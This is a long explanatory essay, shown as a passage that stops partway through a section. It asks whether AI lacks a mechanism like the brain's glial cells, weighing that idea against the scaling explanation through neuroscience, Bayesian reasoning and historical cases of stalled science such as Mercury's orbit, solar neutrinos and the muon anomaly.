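# Do stalled problems hide unknown mechanisms? Glial cells, reasoning and the scaling explanation of AI progress

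## The two explanations, and what glial cells are

Glial cells, or glia, are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They are about as numerous as its neurons, but for most of a century neuroscientists paid them far less attention. The artificial neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT are built from units modeled on neurons and contain nothing that corresponds to glia. Some people suspect that this gap is why machines do not reason as people do. Others think that applying more computation, data and training to known kinds of network explains AI's progress so far and will explain most of its future progress.

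In a typical exchange on internet forums, one person writes that a model of the brain without glia would not produce the same output as the brain. They add that nobody yet understands how glia and neurons interact, that hardly anyone studied this until recently, and that machines will not reason like people until somebody works it out. Another person replies that glia matter to the brain but add little to what a machine would have to compute, and that larger networks keep passing tests that sceptics said would require a new idea.

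Some scientists take the first side too. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Srikanth Ramaswamy, head of the neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, says that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain and that adding biological detail would do much to change that. The same article notes that such networks can already beat the world champions at chess and Go and predict the structure of almost any known protein.

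The forum argument moves from copying a brain to building a reasoner, which is a different project. A faithful simulation of a particular brain has to include whatever changes that brain's output, which certainly includes glia, but a machine that can do algebra may not have to. People also use the word "reasoning" differently. Most people in this dispute mean the ability to reach, over several steps, an answer one has not memorised, which a test can measure. Some mean more than that. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the programs "do not understand anything", and it is hard to see how a test score could change his mind.

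### Neurons and their neighbours

A neuron receives signals on branching arms called dendrites. If enough excitation arrives, a burst of electricity runs down the cell's long fibre, the axon, and the tips of the axon release molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and bind to the next neuron. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse. Some neurotransmitters make the receiving neuron more likely to fire and others make it less likely. All this takes milliseconds. Learning consists largely of strengthening some synapses and weakening others, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949.

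Neurons do much of the brain's cognitive work "but not all of it", according to The Economist's *Neurons are not the only brain cells that think*. The article divides the brain's glia into microglia, oligodendrocytes and astrocytes. Microglia are the brain's immune cells. They clear away debris from dead and injured cells and, according to Discover's *The Dark Matter of the Human Brain*, prune surplus branches from neurons while connections are forming. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in insulation that keeps the electrical signal from leaking away. Either type could affect how well a person thinks, but the argument about reasoning nearly always concerns astrocytes, star-shaped cells with many fine branches, because of where those branches go.

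A single human astrocyte can reach as many as 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*. *The computational power of the human brain* (2023), a review article in a neuroscience journal, reports that astrocytes tightly wrap most of the brain's synapses. Neuroscientists call the arrangement of sending neuron, receiving neuron and surrounding astrocyte the tripartite synapse.

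Researchers took a long time to learn what the astrocyte does there. By the 1950s they knew that it clears leftover neurotransmitter, keeps potassium at a safe level and supplies substances that neurons need for energy. Most scientists looked no further than this housekeeping until 1989. That year Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, was studying whether the neurotransmitter glutamate could poison brain cells. He had put astrocytes in the dish only because they help to keep neurons alive. The dish also held a dye that glows in the presence of calcium, and when he added glutamate, waves of light spread from one astrocyte to the next. Smith's group proposed in 1990 that networks of astrocytes might be a long-range signalling system.

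These calcium signals, rises of calcium inside the cell, last from seconds to minutes. They are thousands of times slower than signaling between neurons, so astrocytes are poor candidates for carrying the individual steps of a quick inference. They are better suited to neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how strongly whole circuits respond. For example, when something startles an animal, neurons deep in the brainstem release norepinephrine across much of the brain, and astrocytes respond with calcium waves. Researchers argued loudly at conferences for years about whether astrocytes then change what neurons do. Tufts University's *Astrocytes* presents one group of specialists' current view that the cells play a part in memory formation, mood and attention.

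### Artificial networks and the cost of training them

An artificial neuron is a line of arithmetic. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. A common choice of f turns every negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and b is zero, then the total is −1.5 and the unit outputs zero. If the second weight were 0.5 instead, the unit would output 1.5. A network consists of layers of these units, each layer feeding the next, and nearly everything it learns is in the weights.

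Training is the process of finding good weights. The perceptron of 1958, the first machine of this kind, read a row of holes in a card, predicted whether the next hole would fall on the left or the right, and adjusted its weights according to whether the prediction was correct. With several layers the job gets harder, since any of a great many weights might be responsible for an error. Backpropagation solves this. Starting at the output and working back, the procedure calculates for each weight how much the error E would change if that weight moved a little, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

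new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating the update over enough examples reduces the error. A 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the method influential, though Quanta Magazine notes that the method did not come directly from neuroscience. Practical networks had only about three layers in the 1990s. They reached dozens and then hundreds in the 2010s, once computer scientists learned to run many calculations at the same time.

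Today's large language models use a type of network called the transformer, introduced in 2017. They are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The transformer's distinguishing feature is self-attention, an operation that weights each item of the input by its relevance to every other. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", self-attention lets the network give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

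Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, in FLOP, single operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A rough count is easy to derive. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections by backpropagation costs about twice as much again. That makes about 6 FLOP per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

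A network with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A network with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as many tokens, would need a hundred times as much computation. Scaling means increasing the number of weights, the number of training tokens and the amount of computation.

### Four claims inside the glial argument

"AI needs what glia do" sounds like one claim. It contains four, and each needs its own evidence:

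1. Glia influence thinking.
2. Human reasoning needs them.
3. Nothing built from neuron-like units can do their job.
4. AI therefore needs an equivalent it does not have.

The first two claims can be true of an organ while the last two are false, as the heart shows. The heart influences thinking, since it is harder to do sums when it is pounding. Human reasoning also needs the heart, because a person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds. But no computer needs a heart, because the heart supplies brain cells with oxygen and sugar, and a computer runs on electricity. So even strong evidence that the first two claims are true of glia doesn't show that the last two are.

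The Picower Institute describes work in which researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT edited genes in mice to disrupt how astrocytes maintain the supply of GABA, a neurotransmitter that quiets neurons, in the part of the brain that handles vision. The neurons' patterns of activity then became a less accurate representation of what the mice were seeing. That is good evidence for claim 1. But the job the researchers disrupted was supplying GABA, which artificial networks don't use.

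Evidence from people tends to be weaker. Hablando en Plata's *¿Por qué perdemos capacidad para resolver problemas con la edad?* reports on tissue that surgeons removed from 29 patients with epilepsy. Patients with higher numbers of abnormal immature astroglia tended to score lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But the older patients had more of these cells, and fluid intelligence declines with age, so age could explain the correlation, which does not by itself establish claim 2.

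Astrocytes differ from hearts in a way that makes claim 3 worth taking seriously. A heart pumps blood whatever its owner is thinking about, but an astrocyte responds to what the neurons around it are doing and may alter what they do next, which begins to look like handling information. This doesn't establish claim 3, because artificial neurons can handle information too. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network of them can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs, over a limited range, as closely as one likes. If an astrocyte keeps a slow tally of nearby activity, for example, a few artificial units with connections back to themselves can also keep one. So unless glia contribute something other than computation, claim 3 has to be that imitating them would take far too many units in practice, or that training would never find the right weights.

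Claim 4 is harder still to establish, because even if glia did something that artificial neurons could not imitate, a machine might solve the same problems another way. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Engineers might also have built an equivalent of what glia do into AI years ago without knowing it. MIT News reported in 2023 on researchers who hypothesise that networks of neurons and astrocytes could carry out the operations of a transformer.

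### What "missing" can mean

People who say that something is missing from AI may mean several things. One is that the missing ingredient is unknown to science. For example, scientists don't yet know whether astrocytes store part of a memory. Jun Nagai of the RIKEN Center for Brain Science, whose experiments on mice are among the best evidence that they might, says in The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) that it is too early to count them as part of the memory trace.

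Alternatively, biologists may know the ingredient well enough while AI systems lack it. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an article from the software research company Galois, says neural networks leave glia "totally unaccounted for", which is an accurate description of the networks. (The article also says glia outnumber neurons three to one, but AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* cites a direct count that found about equal numbers.) Neuromodulators are a similar case. Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, says one would have no idea where to put them in an artificial network, though Ramaswamy's team has proposed a way to build in the kind of information they provide.

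Alternatively, AI may already have the ingredient but not enough of it. To recognise faces, the three-layer networks of the 1990s mostly needed more layers, more examples and faster chips, though an observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that such machines lacked something essential to the task.

The first case calls for a discovery, the second for an engineering project, and the third for a bigger budget. The forum argument switches between the first two. It combines a fact about neuroscience, that nobody fully understands glia, with a fact about engineering, that artificial networks have none. Neither fact shows that the lack of glia is what holds a machine back. A machine that fails a reasoning test fails in much the same way whether it needs an undiscovered principle or ten times as much training compute.

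Both explanations have a strong and a moderate form. In the strong form of the scaling explanation, current networks and training methods will reach human-level reasoning if given enough compute and data. The moderate form also allows for incremental changes to known methods, such as a better training task or a form of self-attention that needs less compute. The moderate form fits the history of AI better, because backpropagation and the transformer were both ideas, and no amount of hardware would have turned a perceptron into a chatbot without them. Anyone who holds the strong form has to maintain that all the necessary ideas have already been found.

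The biological version of the missing-mechanism claim ties the missing ingredient to living tissue or its chemistry. The chemists Gerard Marx and Chaim Gilon offered one such account in August 2026. They propose that the brain stores memories in the mesh of proteins and sugars around its cells, especially astrocytes. In their model, metal ions and neurotransmitters record how an experience felt, and thought arises from retrieving and interpreting these memories. Because electronics lack this chemistry, they conclude that computers are neither conscious nor intelligent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Kan AI ooit denken zoals jij?* points out that the two ran no experiment and suggest no test that could refute the model, and that Marx's company hopes to develop "memory materials". Marx and Gilon do not deny that AI keeps getting more capable. Xinhua's *Memory may involve brain chemistry, not just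 electrical signals* (2026) describes their doubt about AI as one about consciousness. A doubt about consciousness gives no reason to expect any particular failure on a reasoning test.

The architectural form of the claim is that AI lacks some arrangement or procedure that evolution happened to build from cells and engineers could build from code. Ramaswamy holds this view, despite his discussion of biological detail. He says that brain-inspired computing doesn't require chemistry, and that one can turn the idea of a molecule into an algorithm that does the equivalent work across a circuit. In *Why AI may need to think more like the brain’s other half*, Brodsky similarly suggests that a model from IBM researchers, in which astrocytes help to store memories, could guide the design of future AI.

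The architectural claim and the moderate scaling explanation can both describe the same event. Suppose a laboratory adds slow, astrocyte-like memory units to a transformer, and the new system needs only a tenth of the data to learn. Supporters of the architectural claim will say the missing mechanism has been found, while supporters of the scaling explanation will call it another incremental change. Nobody can settle that disagreement afterwards by looking at the code. Supporters of the architectural claim would have to say beforehand what networks without the mechanism cannot do at any affordable size, then wait to see whether a larger network without it can.

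## What past stalled sciences show about unknown mechanisms

Several times in the history of science, scientists have been stuck because of something nobody knew about, and people who suspect that AI lacks an undiscovered ingredient often cite these cases. But scientists have also been stuck for decades on problems that they later solved with mechanisms they already knew about, once they had more data or better methods. It was often possible to tell at the time which kind of problem they had.

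### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard of the Paris Observatory published tables predicting the positions of Uranus, but the planet soon strayed from them. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes out of place, roughly a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon. Astronomers could measure positions much more precisely than that. They could also calculate the pull of the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, but after they had allowed for all of it, the two arcminutes remained, a leftover that scientists call a residual.

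Bouvard suspected an eighth planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it would have to be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter in September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted position.

Le Verrier then found a residual in Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 arcseconds of this shift, and the pull of the other planets for about 530. In 1859 Le Verrier put the remainder at 38 arcseconds, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43.

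Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing it cross the Sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it during eclipses for decades, without ever confirming a sighting. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law instead, so that gravity would weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. The explanation came from Albert Einstein in 1915. According to general relativity, the orbit turns by an extra angle on each circuit, in radians:

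extra turn = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

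Le Verrier was right both times that something was missing, but his explanation was right only once. In a later search, the anomaly itself turned out not to exist. Early in the twentieth century Percival Lowell thought that Uranus and Neptune still showed small irregularities, and he blamed a "Planet X". Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to prove him right. But in 1978 astronomers discovered a moon of Pluto, which let them work out Pluto's mass, and it was much too small to cause the irregularities. The spacecraft Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, and its measurements lowered the estimate of Neptune's mass by about half a percent. When Myles Standish redid the calculation with the new mass, the irregularities disappeared.

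### Kelvin's two ages, and the missing neutrinos

In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the way it loses heat. He assumed that it began as molten rock at about 3,900°C and had cooled by conduction ever since. Rock gets hotter with depth, and in a cooling body this rise becomes gentler with age, so the rise can serve as a clock:

age = T² / (π × κ × g²)

T is the starting temperature, κ is how readily heat spreads through rock, and g is the rise in temperature with depth. With a rise of about 36°C per kilometre, the formula gives roughly 98 million years. Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years and favoured the low end later in life, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

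Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low mainly because he left out convection, which physicists already understood. His former assistant John Perry pointed this out in 1895, before anyone knew that radioactive materials gave off heat. Perry argued that if the Earth's interior is partly fluid, currents of hot material carry heat upwards much faster than conduction can. They keep the crust supplied with heat, so the temperature rise with depth near the surface stays steep for much longer. On that assumption the Earth could be two or three billion years old. Kelvin's error is usually explained by his not knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Radioactive heat alone would have changed his answer far less, because in 100 million years conduction draws heat only from about the outermost hundred kilometres.

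Explaining the Sun's heat did require a new mechanism. Kelvin thought the heat came from matter falling together under gravity, which could keep the Sun shining for a few tens of millions of years. Any chemical fuel would have lasted only thousands. The real source is nuclear fusion, which physicists worked out in the 1920s and 1930s. Kelvin had allowed for this possibility in 1862, when he made his estimate conditional on there being no sources of heat "now unknown to us".

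Fusion in the Sun produces neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In the 1960s Raymond Davis set out to detect them with a tank of 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid deep in a gold mine in South Dakota. Very rarely, a neutrino turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into an argon atom, which Davis could flush out and count. From 1968 onwards he found about a third as many argon atoms as John Bahcall had predicted from a model of the Sun.

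Many physicists blamed the solar model, with good reason. The number of neutrinos that Davis could detect depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, so a centre only 4 percent cooler than Bahcall assumed would have explained the whole deficit. In the 1990s, researchers used vibrations of the Sun's surface to work out the speed of sound inside it, and the result matched the model to within a fraction of a percent. That made a cooler centre very hard to defend. In 2002 the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which could count electron neutrinos and the total of all three types, reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million in total, close to the 5.05 million that the solar model predicted. Most of the neutrinos had changed type on the way to Earth, which the accepted theory of particles did not allow. Davis's deficit became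 much stronger evidence of new physics after other researchers checked the solar model, even though the deficit itself had hardly changed in thirty years.

### Height and protein shapes

In 2009 geneticists had not found most of the genes for height. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) defines heritability as the fraction of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic inheritance. Comparisons of identical and non-identical twins put the heritability of height at about 80 percent, but the forty or so genetic variants that researchers had linked to height explained only about 5 percent of the variation. Teri Manolio and colleagues described this gap that year in a paper on "missing heritability", and geneticists proposed many explanations. Some suggested interactions between genes, and others suggested chemical marks on DNA that parents might pass to their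 children.

The main explanation was that height depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. By geneticists' usual standard of proof, a study needs about 400,000 people to reliably detect a variant that accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation. The 2009 studies had tens of thousands. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues estimated the combined effect of about 295,000 common variants instead of trying to identify individual ones. Together these variants accounted for 45 percent of the variation in height.

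Identifying the variants one by one took longer. *Analysis of the genetic basis of height in large Jewish nuclear families* reported in 2019 that the known variants still explained only about 20 percent of the heritability of height. A later study of 5.4 million people raised the number of known variants to 12,111, which explain about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Rare variants supply much of the rest. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* reports that, among 167,348 people, rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes accounted for 21.9 percent of the variation in height. Common and rare variants together matched estimates from family trees for 11 of the 31 traits studied. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analyzed 34 traits using the whole genomes of 347,630 people. On average they recovered 88 percent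 of the heritability estimated from family trees, 68 percent from common variants and 20 percent from rare ones.

*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* describes "many additional genetic factors" for height as still undiscovered, but these are further variants, not a new kind of inheritance. Some of the gap may also never have existed. Twin studies assume that identical twins grow up in surroundings no more similar than those of non-identical twins. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of 80 percent was too high, and Young cautions that sequencing more genomes won't correct it.

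Biologists were stuck for longer on predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Christian Anfinsen's experiments around 1960 indicated that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, and physicists knew the forces between the atoms. Yet for half a century nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the order. Since 1994 research groups have competed every two years to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction out of 100 and regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best groups scored around 40 in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 in 2020.

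AlphaFold 2 did not depend on a newly discovered force or biological principle. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and from large databases of related proteins, using a network built around a form of self-attention. The computation was fairly modest, equivalent to one or two hundred graphics chips running for a few weeks. Earlier researchers had lacked some of the data and a good way to use it, so the case supports the moderate form of the scaling explanation better than the strong one. AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished shape without showing how the chain folds into it, so biologists who wanted to understand folding itself could fairly say their question was still open.

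### The muon discrepancy

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. In the simplest quantum theory, the strength of this magnet, g, is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear around the muon make g slightly larger, so physicists study the excess, a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute to the excess too. If the measured excess is larger than the known particles can account for, something new may be responsible.

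For about twenty years, the measured value of the muon's magnetic moment seemed too large. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found the gap first. Fermilab's first result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023) reported a gap of 5.0 standard deviations from the 2020 prediction. If the stated uncertainties are right, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

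| | Value of a (× 10⁻¹¹) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Measured average, 2023 | 116,592,059 | 22 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The gap closed in 2025 because physicists revised the prediction. The difficult part of the prediction is the contribution of hadrons, particles made of quarks. For the 2020 value, physicists calculated this contribution from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles and count the hadrons produced, mostly pairs of pions. Then a Russian experiment, CMD-3, counted noticeably more pion pairs than earlier experiments had. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) puts the disagreement between CMD-3 and an Italian experiment, KLOE, at more than five standard deviations. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in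 the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the international group responsible for the prediction decided it could no longer combine such data meaningfully.

The group switched to lattice calculations, in which supercomputers simulate quarks on a grid of points in space and time. These calculations had only recently become precise enough, and the average the group used draws on 17 papers from eight independent collaborations. The main hadron term rose from 6,931 to 7,132 in the units of the table (*Precision Muon Physics*, 2026). This increase accounts for most of the shift in the prediction. The gap between measurement and prediction is now 38, with an uncertainty of 63.

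Fermilab's final value, reported by Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, was close to the earlier ones. The 2020 prediction would have put the discrepancy at nearly six standard deviations. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, recall that better measurements had seemed to make the discrepancy "stronger and stronger". But measuring the muon more precisely could not reveal a mistake in the prediction. The 2023 paper reported a discrepancy of 5.0 standard deviations, but it also cited CMD-3 and an early lattice calculation, and said that an updated prediction would probably shrink the gap.

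Such mistakes are easy to make. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e-→π+π-(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) reports a new measurement of the pion pairs, made by a different method with data from the BaBar experiment in California. Its estimate of the pion contribution is 126 units higher than BaBar's 2009 figure, a difference about half the size of the 2023 muon discrepancy. In the most important energy range, it is also about 2 percent higher than a preliminary version from 2025, mainly because that version contained a bookkeeping error. Two percent in that range amounts to roughly 90 units, twice the total uncertainty physicists gave for the 2020 prediction.

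Nobody has explained why the pion experiments disagree, and the new prediction's uncertainty is about four times the measurement's. An undiscovered particle could still be contributing to the measured value if its effect is small enough.

### How far a stall should move anyone

We can't conclude from these cases that an unknown mechanism turns up about half the time, because nobody drew them at random and different examples could give almost any fraction. Neptune is famous because the search for it succeeded spectacularly, while many sciences have got past a bad decade by collecting more data, and those episodes never became well known. Any list of solved cases also omits the problems that are still unsolved. It's also unclear how to count a case like Kelvin's, since he was wrong about the Earth for one reason and about the Sun for another.

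The details of the cases are more useful than the count. Mercury's orbit was strong evidence of something new because it differed by a measured amount from an exact prediction, based on quantities astronomers had checked. The shortage of solar neutrinos became strong evidence once researchers had checked the temperature of the Sun's centre. Lowell and the muon physicists also had exact predictions, but in each case an input was wrong or in doubt. The geneticists of 2009 could have worked out that their studies were too small to find most of the variants, so they should have expected to fail whether or not anything unknown was involved.

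Bayes' rule gives a way to express this in numbers. Let U be the hypothesis that something unknown is responsible, K the hypothesis that known mechanisms suffice, and E the evidence. Then:

P(U given E) / P(K given E) = [P(E given U) / P(E given K)] × [P(U) / P(K)]

The last fraction is the odds before the evidence came in. The fraction in square brackets before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 10 percent chance of an unknown mechanism, which is odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

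| Evidence | Probability under U | Probability under K | Likelihood ratio | Chance of U afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years without success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Precise residual, inputs checked | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 92% |
| Precise residual, inputs in doubt | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |

In the first row, a hard problem would probably have lasted ten years even without an unknown mechanism, so the stall moves the estimate by only one percentage point. In the second row, the residual multiplies the odds of an unknown mechanism by 100. The third row is closer to the muon case. Chance alone would produce a five-standard-deviation gap less than once in a million times, but a bad input or something else that involves no new physics could also produce one. If the total probability of such a gap without new physics is 5 percent, an unknown mechanism is still less likely than not after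 the residual is taken into account.

A machine's failure on a reasoning test usually belongs in the first row. No theory predicts how well a network of a given size should reason, so there is no exact figure to compare the result with. Models need much more data than people to learn the same things, and that gap is a better candidate for a residual, though its size depends on how one counts the data.

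### Explanations nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists are too quick to assume they have considered every possibility. Much of science proceeds by elimination, in which researchers list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the last. This works only if the true explanation was on the list, and in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't. According to Votsis's review of the book, he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He thinks today's scientists are very unlikely to have considered every plausible theory when their predecessors did not, according to *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023). Mercury is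 a good example, since no astronomer in 1860 would have listed curved spacetime as an option.

The main reply to Stanford is that his examples are largely of individuals, such as Charles Darwin and his theory of heredity, while a whole scientific community may think of what each of its members misses. Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses this objection in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. A field with thousands of researchers, many of whom want to prove the others wrong, should do better than one scientist, but it is hard to say how much better because they can all miss the same possibility. Mizrahi objects that if this kind of induction is sound, philosophers who accept it should not believe their own position either. That is a problem for Stanford's philosophy, but it doesn't show that neuroscientists have a complete list of possible mechanisms.

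Stanford's argument is sometimes useful to people who doubt the scaling explanation, since it gives them a reason to expect surprises. Those surprises could be new ingredients, but they could also be new ways of using familiar ones. In 2016 nobody working on protein structure had thought of AlphaFold 2, which was a better way to use known methods and existing data.

In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger ask when a failure to find alternatives to a theory should make scientists more confident in it. A search may fail because there are few alternatives to find, or because the problem is too hard for the people looking. If scientists start out unsure how many alternatives exist, and a search is more likely to fail when there are few, then a failed search is some evidence that there are few. It is therefore also some evidence for the theory,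 because a theory with fewer rivals is more likely to be the right one.

A failed search for alternatives to a theory can raise the chance that none exist substantially or hardly at all. Suppose that chance is 50 percent before the search. If the search would miss existing alternatives half the time, its failure raises the chance to 67 percent. If the problem is so hard that the search would miss them 95 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 51 percent.

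Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because only people who already believe that something other than observation can support a theory will accept it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) removes the assumption that the number of alternatives is unrelated to the complexity of the problem, and examines the limits of the resulting argument. Another objection is that the argument makes a significant difference only for someone who starts with convenient probabilities. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a field with a record of success. This seems right as far as it goes, because if researchers in a field have usually found the alternatives that existed, their failure to find any is some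 evidence that there are none.

Both sides of the dispute over AI argue from a failed search. Some say nobody can explain how neurons alone could produce human reasoning, so glia must contribute. Others say nobody has built a working rival to large networks, so large networks must be the way forward. The strength of both arguments depends on how hard people have looked. Neuroscientists neglected glia for decades, and AI companies have spent far more on scaling than on finding alternatives, so neither failed search is very informative.

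Philosophers use the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet proposed. It is hard to use in Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Le Verrier's hypothesis about Neptune implied a definite path for Uranus, but "something else that nobody has thought of" implies no path, so any probability assigned to the evidence under it is largely a guess. The 0.3 in the table above is such a guess. The estimates under K are more reliable because known mechanisms make predictions that people can check, and the evidence in the second row was so strong because its probability under K was small.

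The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only hypotheses that somebody has stated. The catch-all then drops out of the odds form of Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of one named hypothesis by that of another. But the more probable hypothesis may still be false. Besides Vulcan, Le Verrier considered whether Venus might be about a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, which would also have explained Mercury's orbit. He rejected this idea in favor of Vulcan, which turned out not to exist, because a heavier Venus would have disturbed the Earth's orbit too.

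### From something unknown to glia

The probability that something is missing has to be divided among all the things that might be missing. Suppose a precise, unexplained discrepancy in AI convinces someone that there is a 90 percent chance of a missing ingredient. If they give half of that to ingredients nobody has thought of and divide the rest equally among five named candidates, including glia, then glia get 9 percent. Stronger evidence that something is missing could raise that figure only to 10 percent, even if it made them certain.

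A candidate needs evidence that its rivals would not also predict. Galle found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Vulcan's supporters could also say roughly where to look, but observers found nothing. Mercury's 43 arcseconds remained unexplained, so there was still a case for something unknown. Similarly, AI could still lack an ingredient even if an experiment showed that glia do nothing special for reasoning. A large, well-measured gap between people and machines would also not be enough to show that glia account for it.

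## Animal experiments that switch astrocytes on and off

Glia are among the easiest of AI's possible missing ingredients to test in animals, because researchers can find them, disable or activate them, and see what the animal does. Most of this work concerns astrocytes, and it leaves little doubt that they influence behaviour. Fish with disabled astrocytes keep swimming when they would normally give up, and activating certain astrocytes can make a mouse freeze in fear. The role of astrocytes in reasoning is much less clear, because hardly any of the experiments required an animal to work anything out.

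### How to change one kind of cell

Astrocytes don't produce the electrical bursts that neurons do, so researchers usually follow their activity through calcium. They give the cells a gene for a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, then film them through a microscope. *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease* (Gaborit, Arabi and Mariotti, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. As mice approached a reward in a familiar virtual place, astrocytes there became more active. Their calcium also carried information about the animal's position, some of it different from the information in neurons' activity. But filming cannot show whether anything depends on these signals. An astrocyte surrounded by neurons that respond to position will probably reflect position too, even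 if it does nothing with that information.

To find out what astrocytes cause, researchers have to interfere with them. The bluntest way is to kill them. Young zebrafish are nearly transparent, so a focused laser can destroy chosen cells and spare most of their neighbours. In rats, researchers more often inject L-α-aminoadipate, a toxin that mainly damages astrocytes. If the animal then behaves differently, the astrocytes probably contributed to the original behaviour, though possibly only through routine maintenance. Andrianov and Gaisler-Salomon (2026), in *Constellations of Thought*, also warn that such chemicals can affect neurons directly.

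Gene deletion is more selective. Geneticists breed mice with a short marker on each side of a gene, then use a virus to deliver an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between them. A stretch of DNA in front of the enzyme's gene makes the enzyme work mainly in astrocytes. The astrocytes survive but lack the deleted gene. The targeting isn't perfect, because the stretch researchers use most often comes from a gene that is also active in neural stem cells. And if the deleted gene has been missing since before birth, the brain may have compensated as it grew, so some researchers delete it in adult mice instead.

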